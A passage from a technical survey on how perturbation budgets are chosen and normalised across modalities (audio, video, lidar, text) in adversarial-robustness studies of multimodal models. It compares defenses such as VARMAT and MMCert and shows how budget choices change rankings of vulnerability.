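On the thermal images, the head has presumably learned to tell attacked embeddings from clean ones and to treat them differently. These images have only two classes, so every successful attack on the original model changes the right answer to the one wrong answer. The original model was right on 8.9%, 1.6% and 0.2% of the attacked images at the three budgets, so reversing its answers would give 91.1%, 98.4% and 99.8%. The defended model's scores of 93.0%, 97.6% and 98.6% are within two percentage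 points of these. Its 74.5% on clean images shows that it does not reverse every answer. A larger budget makes the attacked embeddings more distinctive and more like those used in training, which would explain why the defended model's accuracy rises with the budget. If the attacks on point clouds clipped their coordinates, the head could also have learned to recognize clipped objects better than whole ones.

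At 8/255, the defense appears to add 98.4 points on thermal images, 61.5 on point clouds and 46.8 on audio, but only 4.4 on ImageNet. This gap doesn't establish that non-visual modalities are easier to repair than photographs, because the head may have a shortcut on those modalities that isn't available on photographs.

It also affects how defenses compare. Liao and colleagues judge cross-entropy the best of their three losses and find that InfoNCE, a loss that pulls embeddings of the same class together, performs poorly under attack. On thermal images, the InfoNCE head scored 83.5% on clean inputs and 42.3%, 26.7% and 17.6% at the three budgets. Its accuracy at least falls as the budget grows, as it should. Cross-entropy may therefore rank first partly because models trained with it learned the most about one fixed set of attacks.

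### Three answers from Kinetics-Sounds

Older studies of sound and video also used one ε for both modalities, and they disagreed about which was more vulnerable. Three of them used Kinetics-Sounds, the audio-video dataset from the previous section. Li, Qu and colleagues (2022), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Large-Scale Audio Visual Learning*, reported that attacks on the sound had no effect and that the model's robustness depended on video. Yang and colleagues found audio more vulnerable. In an earlier experiment, Tian and Xu found video slightly more vulnerable.

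| | Li and colleagues | Yang and colleagues | Tian and Xu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound input | energies in frequency bands | not described | waveform |
| Visual input | video clip | three frames | one frame |
| Attack | PGD, L2, ε = 0.1 | PGD, L2, ε = 1.0 | FGSM, L-infinity |
| Classes | 34 | 31 | 27 |
| Clean accuracy (%) | 86.5 | 64.3 | 72.4 |
| Accuracy with sound attacked (%) | 85.6 | 11.0 | 33.4 |
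| Accuracy with video attacked (%) | 6.6 | 61.6 | 15.1 |

The tenfold difference in ε between the two L2 studies cannot explain why they disagree. Li and colleagues' video branch failed at 0.1, while Yang and colleagues' lost only 2.7 points at 1.0, and their video attack would have done even less damage at 0.1. Li and colleagues' sound attack might have caught up with their video attack at 1.0, but the video attack would still have left at most 6.6%.

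The input formats could explain part of it. An L2 budget of 0.1 is very small for a spectrogram. Suppose ten seconds of sound become 1,000 time steps with 64 frequency bands each. Spread evenly, the budget changes each of the 64,000 values by 0.0004, which is less than 0.002 dB if the values are natural logarithms of energy. A change that small may well have no effect.

However, Li and colleagues also attacked a model trained on AudioSet, a much larger collection labelled by sound events, using the same kind of sound features and the same ε. Attacking the sound lowered mean average precision, whose best value is 1, from 0.427 to 0.310, while attacking the video lowered it to 0.339. So an L2 budget of 0.1 was large enough for an attack on sound to substantially reduce performance when the task depended on sound. Li and colleagues explain their results by which modality dominates each task,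 and note that a model with sound alone performed poorly on Kinetics-Sounds.

The other two studies fit this explanation. When Yang and colleagues removed the sound, accuracy fell to 23.0%, but without the frames it was still 48.0%, so their model relied mainly on sound. Tian and Xu trained a separate model on each modality and got 36.0% accuracy from sound and 66.1% from a single frame. In all three studies, attacks did more damage when they targeted the modality that carried more of the information the model used. This finding is more trustworthy than any of the three rankings because a model's reliance on a modality does not depend on the units used to measure perturbations.

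The architectures probably account for much of the difference in reliance. Li and colleagues used a video network, which can detect motion, while Yang and colleagues used ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, for both sound and three still frames. When Yang and colleagues replaced the sound network with a transformer, accuracy was 33.9% without the frames and 27.0% without the sound, so changing one encoder removed most of the imbalance.

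It is still unclear which modality is more vulnerable at comparable budgets. Yang and colleagues do not describe how they scaled their audio, and a larger scale would have made the same ε a weaker attack. Their video result also depends partly on the budget. The attack left 61.6%, but an attacker with enough budget to blank out the frames would leave no more than about 48.0%. Separating the effect of scaling from the model's reliance on each modality would require attacking a single trained model with several pairs of budgets, or at least reporting the loss from removing each modality next to the loss from attacking it.

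### Fusion rules and modality-biased defenses

Tian and Xu's experiments on MIT-MUSIC, the dataset of musical instruments from the first section, show how easily a ranking can change even when the data and the attack stay the same. They joined the sound and image features in five ways and attacked each model with one FGSM step:

| Fusion rule | Sound attacked (%) | Image attacked (%) |
|---|---|---|
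| Concatenation | 51.92 | 45.19 |
| Gated concatenation | 45.19 | 43.27 |
| Sum | 35.58 | 45.19 |
| Gated sum | 33.65 | 44.23 |
| FiLM (one modality rescales the other's features) | 28.85 | 39.42 |

The image looks weaker with the two rules that keep the features side by side, and the sound looks weaker with the three that mix them. Some of these gaps are tiny. The gap for gated concatenation is two of the 104 test videos. But the sum differs from concatenation by 17 videos under the sound attack and by none under the image attack. The claim that sound is the weaker modality for recognizing instruments would therefore hold for only some of these models.

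The model from the first section, which also used concatenation, scored 25.00% with the image attacked, compared with 45.19% here. The two scores with the sound attacked were nearly the same, so the gap between the modalities is 25 points in one experiment and 7 in the other. The image budgets were presumably different.

Tian and Xu also noticed that a defense can appear to succeed by ignoring one modality. For example, a model that ignores sound is immune to attacks on sound. To penalize such models, they proposed a score called relative improvement. It adds a model's clean accuracy to its average accuracy under the sound, video and joint attacks, and subtracts the same sum for the undefended model. Ignoring sound should reduce a model's clean accuracy, which lowers its score.

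How much it pays depends on the audio budget. On Kinetics-Sounds, the undefended model in this comparison scored 72.42% on clean clips and 36.40%, 26.35% and 8.09% under the three attacks. A model that used only the frame scored 66.08% on clean clips and under the sound attack, and 18.72% under the other two. Its relative improvement is

(66.08 + 34.50) − (72.42 + 23.61) = 4.55,

so ignoring the sound counts as a modest success. If the audio budget were zero, the frame-only model would keep all its scores. The undefended model would score 72.42% under the sound attack, and 26.35% under both of the others. The relative improvement would become

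(66.08 + 34.50) − (72.42 + 41.71) = −13.55.

The frame-only model goes from a poor defense to a useful one somewhere between these two audio budgets, although the model itself stays the same. The same happens to a defense that Tian and Xu took from image classification and found to rely heavily on vision. Its relative improvement is 8.93 with their budgets and would be −8.61 with no attack on sound. A score that averages over modalities therefore depends on the relative sizes of their budgets, even though its formula has no term for them.

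### Numbers picked by hand

Separate budgets avoid the assumption that an image budget suits every input, but somebody has to choose them. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*, tested models with three modalities each and changed one modality at a time. Their budgets for continuous inputs were L-infinity bounds:

| Task | Budgets |
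|---|---|
| Recognizing actions in kitchen videos (EPIC-Kitchens) | video 8/256, motion 8/256, sound 0.8 |
| Detecting road users (KITTI) | camera image, lidar depth map and stereo depth map 16/256 each |
| Judging sentiment in film reviews (MOSI) | video 8/256, sound 0.8, text one word per sentence |

The audio number is about 26 times the video number. Yang, Lin and colleagues give no reason for the difference, either in the paper or in *Supplementary Materials*, which restates the budgets. The audio budget of 0.8 also applies to different quantities in the two tasks. In the kitchen task, it bounds changes to a spectrogram. In the sentiment task, it bounds changes to Mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, a compact description of the spectrum that speech systems compute by transforming the spectrogram further. Changing one coefficient by 0.8 alters many frequency bands at once, so the two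 audio budgets are not directly comparable, even though they have the same value.

A budget of 16/256 applies to different quantities across the three KITTI inputs, although their shared image format makes it look like a natural common choice. The levels represent brightness in the camera input and distance in the two depth inputs. If the full scale of a depth map covered 80 m, 16/256 of it would be 5 m.

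In the kitchen videos, the budgets were so large that accuracy fell almost to zero whichever modality was attacked, so the results can't show which modality is weakest. The undefended model that concatenates features identified the verb of an action correctly in 59.0% of clean clips, and in 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.1% when the attacker changed the video, the motion or the sound, respectively. The results do show that two clean modalities did not protect the model from a bad third one. The supplement also reports attacks on the features that the encoders compute, with a maximum perturbation of 3 for each modality. These attacks also left almost no correct answers, and that limit is just as arbitrary, because features in different encoders can have very different sizes.

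The sentiment task gives a clearer order of vulnerability. Its two-class accuracy was 79.82% on clean inputs, 56.92% with the sound attacked, 51.23% with the video attacked and 39.50% with one word replaced per sentence. Text looks the most vulnerable and, as on Kinetics-Sounds, the most vulnerable modality is also the most informative. Models trained on one modality alone reached 75.23% with text, 69.09% with video and 59.32% with sound. A model trained without text reached 69.82%, so replacing one word did more harm than having no text. The order might still change with another audio budget, since the audio budget of 0.8 and the text budget of one word are not on a common scale.

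### A defense that drops the attacked input

The defense of Yang, Lin and colleagues supports firmer comparisons. They add a network that uses the features of all three modalities to estimate the probability that each one is inconsistent with the others, and the probability that all are clean. The final layer contains four small fusion networks, three that each leave out one modality and one that uses all three. The estimated probabilities determine the weight of each network. If the sound is inconsistent with the video and the motion, most of the weight goes to the network without sound.

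Unlike the tests of UniBind's defense, these tests used attacks generated with full knowledge of the defended model. In the kitchen task, the defended model identified the correct verb 48.0% of the time when video was attacked, 48.5% for motion and 46.5% for sound. The best earlier method, which learns a gate for each modality, scored 26.0%, 35.9% and 21.3%. For each modality, both defenses faced the same kind of attack with the same budget, so comparing them does not require an exchange rate between modalities. The results could still differ at another budget.

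Yang, Lin and colleagues also trained models that never receive the attacked modality, as an empirical upper limit for a defense that drops it. These models reached 55.8% without video, 50.0% without motion and 53.9% without sound, so the defended model achieved 86%, 97% and 86% of the limits. These limits are a useful reference because they don't depend on any budget, but the defended scores do, so the three percentages still describe defenses against three attacks of unknown relative strength.

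The budgets also affect how easily the defense detects an attack. It identified the attacked modality in 73.4% of video attacks, 88.6% of motion attacks and 84.7% of sound attacks. Yang, Lin and colleagues attribute differences in detection mainly to redundancy, since an altered input stands out more when the other two modalities agree. That is plausible, especially on KITTI, where each modality is nearly sufficient alone and detection rates exceed 93%. But a larger change may also be easier to detect, and the audio budget was numerically the largest. A smaller audio budget could make the sound attack weaker but harder to detect, so accuracy could rise or fall.

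### Two verdicts on text

The hand-picked budgets in *Improving Generalizability and Undetectability for Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Pre-trained Models* (2025), described in the first section, led to the opposite conclusion, that text was harder to attack than images or sound. Yet the text budget of 10% of the tokens is close to the one in the sentiment experiment, since one word is 10% of a ten-word sentence.

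The attacker's task is very different in the two papers. In the sentiment experiment, the attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer. The 2025 attack has to move the altered input's embedding close to those of a chosen target in another modality, for example so that an unrelated picture matches searches for elephants. The attacker also doesn't know the exact wording of the search, so the altered input has to match many similar phrases. Replacing a few words may be enough to make a sentiment model wrong but far too little to move an embedding to a chosen point in the shared space.

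One of the paper's theorems limits how closely an attacker could match the target if it could choose the embedding freely while staying near ordinary inputs to avoid detection. This limit depends on how far apart the two modalities lie in the shared space, not on the perturbation budget. In the main experiments, under an L-infinity bound, the attack succeeded in 98.31% of classification attempts on average, which, according to the paper, suggests that real attacks can come close to the free choice. If so, the L-infinity budget hardly constrained the attack, and a larger one would have changed little. For text, a limit of 10% of the tokens may be a tight constraint, and if so, a larger budget would narrow the gap.

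## Scaling the budget to the size of the signal

A researcher who does not want to pick a number for each modality can pick one fraction, λ, and apply it to all of them. This gives a relative budget,

ε_m = λ · ‖x_m‖,

where ‖x_m‖ is the norm of the clean input in modality m, usually the L2 norm. With λ = 0.01, the attacker may change an image by 1% of the image's norm and a recording by 1% of the recording's norm. The exchange rate between two modalities is the ratio of their norms, so it varies from one input to the next. A bright picture with a quiet soundtrack gets a large image budget and a small audio budget.

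A relative budget cancels the units and also works for inputs of different lengths. Dividing both ‖δ‖ and ‖x‖ by √n gives root-mean-square (RMS) values, so λ relates the typical change per entry to the typical value per entry. For a steady sound, the budget therefore allows the same change per sample in a ten-second clip as in a one-second clip.

### Fractions and decibels

The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) from the first section expresses the same fraction on a logarithmic scale. If the attacker uses the whole budget, then ‖δ‖ = λ‖x‖ and

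SNR = −20·log₁₀ λ.

So λ = 0.01 is 40 dB, λ = 0.1 is 20 dB, and a change as large as the signal itself is 0 dB. More decibels mean a weaker attack. *Dimensionality-Aware Anomaly Detection in Learned Representations of Self-Supervised Speech Models* converts in the other direction, from a target of s decibels to a bound of ‖x‖·10^(−s/20) on the L2 size of the change, with targets from 0 to 40 dB. After 300 steps of PGD, it rescales the perturbation to use the full budget, so that attacks can be compared with babble or a competing talker at the same SNR.

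The training budget need not match the test budget. *TransferBreaker* (2026), a defense for speech recognition, trains at 22 dB and tests at 27 dB, which correspond to λ = 0.079 and λ = 0.045. The larger training budget makes up for an attack that saves compute by taking only 10 steps, and it is acceptable because nobody has to listen to the training examples.

Perturbations with the same SNR can still have different peaks. In *Hearing the Unspoken* (2026), every attack on speech recognition had an average SNR within 0.1 dB of the 20 dB target, but the mean peak (L-infinity size) ranged from 0.034 to 0.063. Some of that range reflects different test recordings, but even on the same recordings, the mean peak was 0.034 for an attack trained on one speech collection and 0.049 for an attack trained on another.

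Images and text can have relative budgets too. *Hard-label based Small Query Black-box Adversarial Attack* (2024) counts an attack on an image as successful only if ‖δ‖/‖x‖ stays below a limit. For text, the signal has to be the embeddings, the vectors that a language model looks up for each token. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) trains GPT-2 Small against changes to these vectors of 5%, 7.5% or 10% of their mean norm in the current batch. *Improving Neural Language Modeling via Adversarial Training* (2019) instead scales the budget to the norm of each word's own vector, so words with shorter vectors get smaller budgets. With both methods, the altered vector usually doesn't match any word's embedding, so a 20 dB budget for text doesn't measure how many words an attacker could replace.

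### Equal decibels, unequal harm

*The More, the Merrier* (2025) tests ConFu, a model that combines images and sound, by adding random noise to one modality at a time. At 10 dB, ConFu's accuracy was 71.2% with noisy sound and 30.2% with noisy images. Part of this gap arises because ConFu's accuracy depends little on the sound. But models with only one modality also show a gap. Noise at 10 dB reduced an image-only model's accuracy from 69.0% to 5.5%, and a sound-only model's from 31.1% to 26.0%.

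The images probably also received more noise than the decibels suggest. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.15 counted as 10 dB, which implies an RMS pixel value of about 0.47. Pixels from 0 to 1 with a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.25 have this RMS, but most of their "signal" is average brightness, which reveals little about what a picture shows. If only the standard deviation counts as signal, the signal-to-noise ratio is 4.4 dB. For sound, the same calculation gives an RMS of about 0.95, close to the RMS of 1 for data with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, so there is probably little to correct.

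This correction does not close the gap. At a nominal 20 dB, the image noise would still be at about 14 dB relative to the standard deviation, and the image-only model scored 35.4%. It lost about half its accuracy, while the sound-only model lost a sixth under stronger noise.

### Where zero lies

Average brightness matters here because a relative budget depends on the origin, and for some modalities the origin is an arbitrary choice.

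Lidar coordinates normally have the sensor as their origin. If N points all lie at about distance d from it, the norm of the cloud is d√N. A relative budget spread evenly over the points lets each of them move by λd:

| Origin of the coordinates | Distance of the points from the origin | Movement allowed at λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor, car nearby | 10 m | 0.1 m |
| Sensor, car far away | 50 m | 0.5 m |
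| Centre of the object | 1 m | 0.01 m |

The object could be the same in all three rows. Moving the origin from the sensor to the object's centre makes the budget 10 or 50 times smaller, although the shape the model has to recognize is unchanged.

A budget that grows with distance has some justification. *A Comprehensive Study of the Robustness for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detectors* (2022) notes that real sensors make errors in both angle and distance. A fixed error in angle moves a point sideways in proportion to its distance, and λ = 0.01 corresponds to an angle of about 0.6 degrees. A fixed error in distance moves the point by the same amount at any range. But distant cars are already harder to recognize because, as *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) explains, far fewer laser pulses hit them. A relative budget therefore allows the largest perturbations where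 the model has the least data.

A single budget for a whole scan is more permissive still. Suppose a scan has 10,000 points at an RMS distance of 20 m, which gives it a norm of 2,000 m. Setting λ = 0.01 then allows an L2 change of 20 m. An attacker who applies all of it to the 100 points of one car can move each of them by 2 m. Distant buildings therefore increase the budget for attacking a nearby car, and cropping them out would make the car look more robust.

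Log spectrograms have the same problem in a less obvious form, because a logarithm turns a change of scale into a shift of origin. Suppose the natural logarithms of energy in a spectrogram have a mean of −6 and a standard deviation of 2 when the waveform runs from −1 to 1. Their RMS is 6.3, so λ = 0.01 allows a typical change of 0.063, or 0.27 dB in loudness. Storing the waveform as 16-bit integers adds 20.8 to every logarithm. For the same sound, the RMS rises to 14.9 and the allowed change rises to 0.65 dB. A relative budget applied to the waveform itself would not be affected by this change of units.

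*Enhancing Audio-Visual Spiking Neural Networks through Semantic-Alignment and Cross-Modal Residual Learning* (2025) sets the noise power for both images and sound to the mean square of the input divided by 10^(SNR/10). Its model receives sound as the logarithm of a spectrogram's amplitudes, with 10⁻⁷ added first to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. The formula refers only to the original input, which could be the waveform or the log spectrogram, and the two give very different amounts of noise for quiet sounds. A silent waveform has no power, so it would get no noise. In the log spectrogram, silence has the value −16.1 everywhere and counts as a very strong signal, so at an SNR of 20 dB it would get noise with a standard deviation of 1.6, or 14 dB in loudness. An amplitude of 1 would count as no signal there, because its logarithm is 0.

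Converting an attacked spectrogram back into sound and measuring the SNR there may not reliably show the size of the perturbation. *Cross-Representation Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (2019) did this and called the result misleading for one type of spectrogram, because reconstruction added enough noise to mask the attack. Even without an attack, the reconstructed audio had a mean SNR of only 8.71 dB.

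### Dividing by the spread of the data

Dividing the budget by the standard deviation gives a ratio that doesn't depend on the origin. Researchers usually compute the standard deviation over a whole dataset, so that every input gets the same budget, including a silent recording, which would otherwise get a budget of zero.

The method is common for tables, whose columns have different units. *Robust Classification of Financial Risk* (2018) standardizes 44 continuous features of loan applications by subtracting each feature's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, then allows the same ε for all of them. *Sparse-by-Design Cross-Modality Prediction* (2026) extends the idea to several modalities by adding random noise of 0.05, 0.10 or 0.20 standard deviations to each continuous feature. *Before Fusion, Ask What to Keep* (2026) replaces a share of the entries in video, sound and text features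 with noise that has each feature's own mean and standard deviation. The replacements look statistically normal individually, and the severity of the test depends mainly on how many entries it replaces.

Scaling by the range of the data works similarly. In *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (2026), ε = 0.05 allows a change of 5% of each feature's range in the training data. That is several thousand bytes for a measure of traffic volume, but only 0.05 for a flag that is either 0 or 1, and no real connection has a flag of 0.05. Scaling by the standard deviation is no better for flags. If a flag is 1 in half of all records, its standard deviation is 0.5, so flipping it is a change of 2 standard deviations. If it is 1 in only 1% of records, flipping it is a change of about 10 standard deviations, even though the attacker's effort may be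 the same.

Standardization can also change a budget by accident. Many image models take standardized pixels, and an attack that applies ε directly to these allows a raw change of ε times the standard deviation. Ma (2026), in *When Fusion Helps and When It Breaks*, avoids this by defining the budget on raw pixels from 0 to 1 and converting it for models that take standardized inputs. Ma's model uses two images, a price chart and a grid of technical indicators, to predict whether the price of gold will rise. If the two images had standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.3, an unconverted ε would let the second change three times as much as the first, even though the reported ε would be the same for both.

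### Noise proportional to each value

Gao, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *Training-Free Robust Multimodal Learning via Sample-Wise Jacobian Regularization*, scale their noise separately for every entry. They replace each value x by (1 + e)x, where e is a random number with mean 0 and standard deviation ω. Entries that are zero never change, and large entries change the most. They also ran ordinary attacks with absolute L-infinity budgets, which makes it possible to compare the two kinds of test on one model. The model here multiplies the class probabilities of a video network and a sound network, corrected for how common each class is, and has no defense. On 100 classes of VGGSound, a collection of labelled video clips, its accuracy was:

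| Change | In the video (%) | In the sound (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5 | 58.5 |
| Scaled noise, ω = 1.5 | 46.0 | 30.5 |
| FGSM, ε = 0.03 | 35.3 | 36.6 |
| PGD, 20 steps of 0.001 | 26.0 | 32.9 |

Sound looks much weaker than video under scaled noise, video looks much weaker under PGD, and the two are almost level under FGSM. The noise differs from the attacks in being random as well as scaled, so the table can't isolate the effect of a relative budget. The noise is also very strong. At ω = 1.5, its SNR is −3.5 dB and about a quarter of the values change sign. Running PGD with a relative budget, or random noise of a fixed size, would separate the effect of scaling from that of randomness.

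The PGD result also differs from the pattern on Kinetics-Sounds, where attacks did more damage to the more informative modality. Here, attacking the video did more harm, even though the video network alone scored only 27.4% and the sound network alone scored 54.4%. The fusion rule may be responsible, because when a model multiplies probabilities, a confidently wrong network can outweigh a correct one.

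### VARMAT's attack on features

Zhang and colleagues set relative budgets on a model's features in both their attack and their defense, VARMAT. They avoid perturbing raw inputs because a budget there requires a standard format with clear limits, which some modalities lack. They mention the tables in a hospital dataset, and modalities such as point clouds that often reach the model as precomputed features. In feature space, the same constraint and attack algorithm work for every modality. *Band Together* (2026), a defense for recommender systems, also attacks the embeddings of images and text, but with a separate ε for each. The disadvantage of working in feature space is that an attacker who controls only a photograph may be unable to produce a particular change in its features.

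The attacked model is HighMMT, from *High-Modality Multimodal Transformer* (2022). It passes every modality through a shared encoder, exchanges information between each pair of modalities, then concatenates and normalizes the results and classifies them. The main dataset is CMU-MOSEI, where the task is to predict a speaker's sentiment from video, text and sound.

The attack begins with the budget ε_m = λ‖x_m‖, where x_m now stands for the features of modality m. A small change δ raises the model's loss by approximately δ·∇L, the first-order term. For a change of fixed size, this is largest when δ points along the gradient, so the attacker chooses

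δ_m = w_m · ε_m · g_m / ‖g_m‖,

where g_m is the gradient of the loss with respect to x_m, and w_m is the share of the budget that goes to modality m. Substituting δ_m into the first-order term gives the expected increase in loss:

ΔL ≈ λ · Σ w_m · ‖g_m‖ · ‖x_m‖.

Zhang and colleagues therefore use ‖g_m‖·‖x_m‖ as the vulnerability of modality m. One forward and one backward pass through the model are enough to compute it. They divide each vulnerability by the sum over all modalities, which gives proportions p_m, and pass these through a softmax with a temperature T:

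w_m = exp(p_m/T) / Σ_k exp(p_k/T).

Suppose the proportions are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and T = 0.5, the value in the paper's main tests. Dividing by T gives 1.2, 0.6 and 0.2. Their exponentials are 3.32, 1.82 and 1.22, which sum to 6.36, so the weights are 0.52, 0.29 and 0.19. A lower T would shift more of the budget to the first modality, and a very high T would split it almost evenly. With three modalities and T = 0.5, no weight can exceed 0.79, even if one modality accounts for all the vulnerability.

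The weighted split is stronger than an even one but is not the worst case. In the example, the expected increase in loss is 0.42 times λ times the summed vulnerabilities. That factor is 0.33 for an even split and 0.60 if the first modality gets the whole budget. The strongest split depends on the shape of the constraint, and under this one it puts the whole budget into a single modality. An even split gives each of three modalities λ/3, so λ = 0.5 allows a change of one sixth of each modality's norm, which is 15.6 dB below the signal.

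### Training against the attack

The defense, VARMAT, does not train on this weighted attack. It builds on fast adversarial training, a family of methods that take one FGSM step per example. Several of these methods start each attack from a perturbation saved in an earlier round, and a budget that keeps shifting between modalities interferes with this reuse. When Zhang and colleagues tried weighted attacks in training, robust accuracy on CMU-MOSEI ranged from 17.51% to 52.14%, depending on the method.

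VARMAT instead trains on evenly split attacks and adds a penalty to the loss:

β · Σ ‖g_m‖.

The penalty pushes the model towards small gradients in every modality, and the modality with the steepest gradient contributes most to it. Zhang and colleagues chose β based on the size of the gradients in an undefended model, setting it to 1,000 for CMU-MOSEI and 50 for their other two datasets.

They trained with λ = 0.01 and tested with λ = 0.2 and 0.5. These are the robust accuracies on CMU-MOSEI at λ = 0.5, for four fast training methods with and without the penalty:

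| Training method | PGD, even split (%) | PGD, weighted split (%) |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS | 55.76 | 55.12 |
| FGSM-EP | 63.77 | 58.86 |
| FGSM-MEP | 63.79 | 58.65 |
| FGSM-PCO | 61.73 | 53.63 |
| FGSM-RS with VARMAT | 68.49 | 64.91 |
| FGSM-EP with VARMAT | 68.58 | 65.00 |
| FGSM-MEP with VARMAT | 67.46 | 64.20 |
| FGSM-PCO with VARMAT | 65.58 | 58.15 |

VARMAT improves all four methods under both splits, but the order of the methods depends on the split. FGSM-PCO beats FGSM-RS by 6 points under the even split and loses to it by 1.5 under the weighted one. The same reversal occurs at λ = 0.2, and on UR-FUNNY, a humour-detection dataset, at λ = 0.5. FGSM-PCO presumably leaves one modality much weaker than the others, and an attack with an even split doesn't exploit this. FGSM-PCO with VARMAT also beats FGSM-EP and FGSM-MEP without it under the even split, but is slightly behind both under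 the weighted one.

Both columns use the same λ and the same relative budgets, and the shares in each sum to 1. So even when researchers agree on a normalization, which defense looks better can depend on how they let the attacker divide the budget.

### A defense that changes its own budget

The expected increase in loss contains the feature norm as well as the gradient norm, so it would seem natural to penalize their product. Zhang and colleagues tested this variant and call it a trap. Training can reduce the product by driving the features towards zero, which they expected to damage the features and overfit the defense to one kind of attack. They then applied the attack to the inputs instead, at λ = 0.1. The table compares the variant with VARMAT in both spaces:

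| Training method | Variant, features attacked (%) | VARMAT, features attacked (%) | Variant, inputs attacked (%) | VARMAT, inputs attacked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS | 75.83 | 68.49 | 7.15 | 9.58 |
| FGSM-EP | 74.52 | 68.58 | 29.51 | 50.03 |
| FGSM-MEP | 74.31 | 67.46 | 13.74 | 39.33 |
| FGSM-PCO | 72.80 | 65.58 | 2.76 | 53.67 |

The variant scores higher in every comparison under feature-space attacks, close to its accuracy on clean data, but lower in every comparison under input attacks. With FGSM-PCO, the gap under input attacks is 51 points.

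A relative budget on features makes such a result possible because the defense can change the features. If training halves their norm, it also halves the change that the attacker may make, so the defense partly determines the strength of the attack it is tested against. Scaling all the features down equally may not help, since later layers can amplify both the features and the attack. But a model can also reduce the norm by dropping a part of the features that carries no information, which shrinks the attack without shrinking the informative part.

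For example, suppose the features of each input are two numbers, (3, u), where u is 1 for positive sentiment and −1 for negative, and the model classifies inputs only by the sign of u. The norm is √10, or 3.16, so λ = 0.5 allows a change of 1.58. Flipping the sign of u takes a change of just over 1, so every attack succeeds. If training replaces the 3 with a 0, the norm falls to 1 and the budget to 0.5, so no attack succeeds. Robust accuracy rises from 0% to 100%, although the model classifies every possible input as before. This is the same problem of the origin, but here the defense determines the origin. It is not known whether training had this effect on the variant in the experiment.

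An absolute budget on features would allow the opposite trick. A model could make its features ten times larger and scale them back down in the next layer, making a fixed ε ten times weaker. The language-model experiments described above update the embeddings during training, so a relative budget is a sensible precaution there. Neither trick works when the attack is on the input, because training cannot change the input.

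Zhang and colleagues caution that their input-space test used the relative constraint from the features without adapting it, so some attacked inputs may lie outside the range possible for their modality. They argue that the results are still informative about the trap, and the comparison between the variant and VARMAT supports this, since both faced the same constraint. The absolute scores are less reliable, because an attacker limited to valid inputs might do less damage.

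The same test leaves it unclear how much of VARMAT's improvement would hold when the attack is on inputs, because Zhang and colleagues do not give input-space scores for the four training methods without the penalty. With FGSM-PCO, VARMAT has the lowest of its four scores when the attack is on features and the highest when it is on inputs. With FGSM-RS, its score falls from 68.49% on features to 9.58% on inputs, at a λ only a fifth as large.

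## Counting the elements an attacker may change

An L0 budget limits how many elements of an input an attacker may change, but not how far each one moves. Rescaling the pixels therefore doesn't affect it, as it would an absolute budget, and neither does shifting the origin of a point cloud, which would affect a relative budget. An L0 budget also suits text, where norm bounds are of little use. An attacker can modify a pixel, a 3D point, an audio sample or a token, and can often add or delete elements too, except in fixed-size images. A limit of "at most eight changes" therefore seems to mean the same thing in all four modalities.

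However, a count ignores how many elements the input has. In *Sparse vs Contiguous Adversarial Pixel Perturbations in Multimodal Models* (2024), Botocan, Meier and Dolamic attacked image-text models by changing 4, 9 or 16 pixels. Sixteen pixels are 0.032% of a 224 × 224 image but 0.019% of the 289 × 289 input of ALIGN, one of the models. In a 32 × 32 image they would be 1.6%. Changing a square patch of 16 pixels fooled ALIGN in 99% of attempts, and Botocan and colleagues found ALIGN more vulnerable than the three models whose image encoders are transformers. Since the same count is a smaller share of ALIGN's input, ALIGN would look weakest by either measure. Across modalities, though, counts and shares can give very different results.

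### Voting over subsamples

*MMCert* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) uses counts to certify models that take several modalities. The defense randomly keeps k_i of the n_i elements in each modality i, and the model classifies what remains. The defense repeats this many times and outputs the class predicted most often. The certificate guarantees that this output stays the same if the attacker changes at most r_i elements in each modality.

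The proof relies on subsamples that miss every changed element. Such a subsample looks the same before and after the attack, so the model's vote on it cannot change. If the attacker modifies r_i elements of modality i, the chance of missing all the changes in every modality is

O = ∏ C(n_i − r_i, k_i) / C(n_i, k_i),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k elements from n. For one modality with 10 elements, of which the defense keeps 2 and the attacker modifies 1, O is 36/45, or 0.8.

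Only the remaining share of subsamples, 1 − O, can produce different votes. In the worst case, the leading class loses 1 − O of the vote and the runner-up gains as much. The certificate therefore requires

p_A − p_B ≥ 2(1 − O),

where p_A and p_B are the vote probabilities of the leading class and the runner-up on the clean input. In the small example, the gap must be at least 0.4. The full theorem also has two rounding terms, which are negligible when the number of possible subsamples is large.

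The defense estimates the vote probabilities from a finite number of votes, because nobody can compute them exactly. It uses a lower confidence bound for p_A and an upper one for p_B. If all 100 votes go to one of eight classes and the error probability is 0.001, the lower bound is (0.001/8)^(1/100), or 0.914. The upper bound for a class without votes is 0.086. The gap between the two bounds therefore cannot exceed about 0.83 with these settings, even if the model is always right.

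### The emotion-recognition experiment

Wang, Fu and colleagues tested MMCert on RAVDESS, a collection of video clips in which actors speak with different emotions. Each clip lasts 3.6 seconds and has 108 image frames and 79,380 audio samples. For each of 100 votes, MMCert kept 5 image frames and 1,000 audio samples. MMCert certified correct answers for more than 40% of the test clips when the attacker could modify eight image frames and eight audio samples.

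The researchers compared the defense with randomized ablation, an earlier certified defense for single images. To apply randomized ablation to a clip, they put all 79,488 elements in one list and kept 3,000 at random. They chose 3,000 so that the two defenses had similar accuracy without an attack. Randomized ablation certified 0% of the clips.

The formula explains much of this contrast:

| Chance of missing | MMCert | Randomized ablation |
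|---|---|---|
| 8 changed image frames | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| 8 changed audio samples | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| All 16 changes | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| Gap needed between the top two classes | 0.78 | 0.92 |

With 100 votes, the largest possible gap is 0.83, so randomized ablation could not have certified a single clip, even if the votes were unanimous. Treating the task as a two-way vote, without dividing the error probability among the classes, would raise the limit only to 0.87. With about 220 votes, clips with unanimous votes would have been certified. The 0% result therefore reflects the number of votes and the size of the subsample, and doesn't show that the model's votes were inconsistent.

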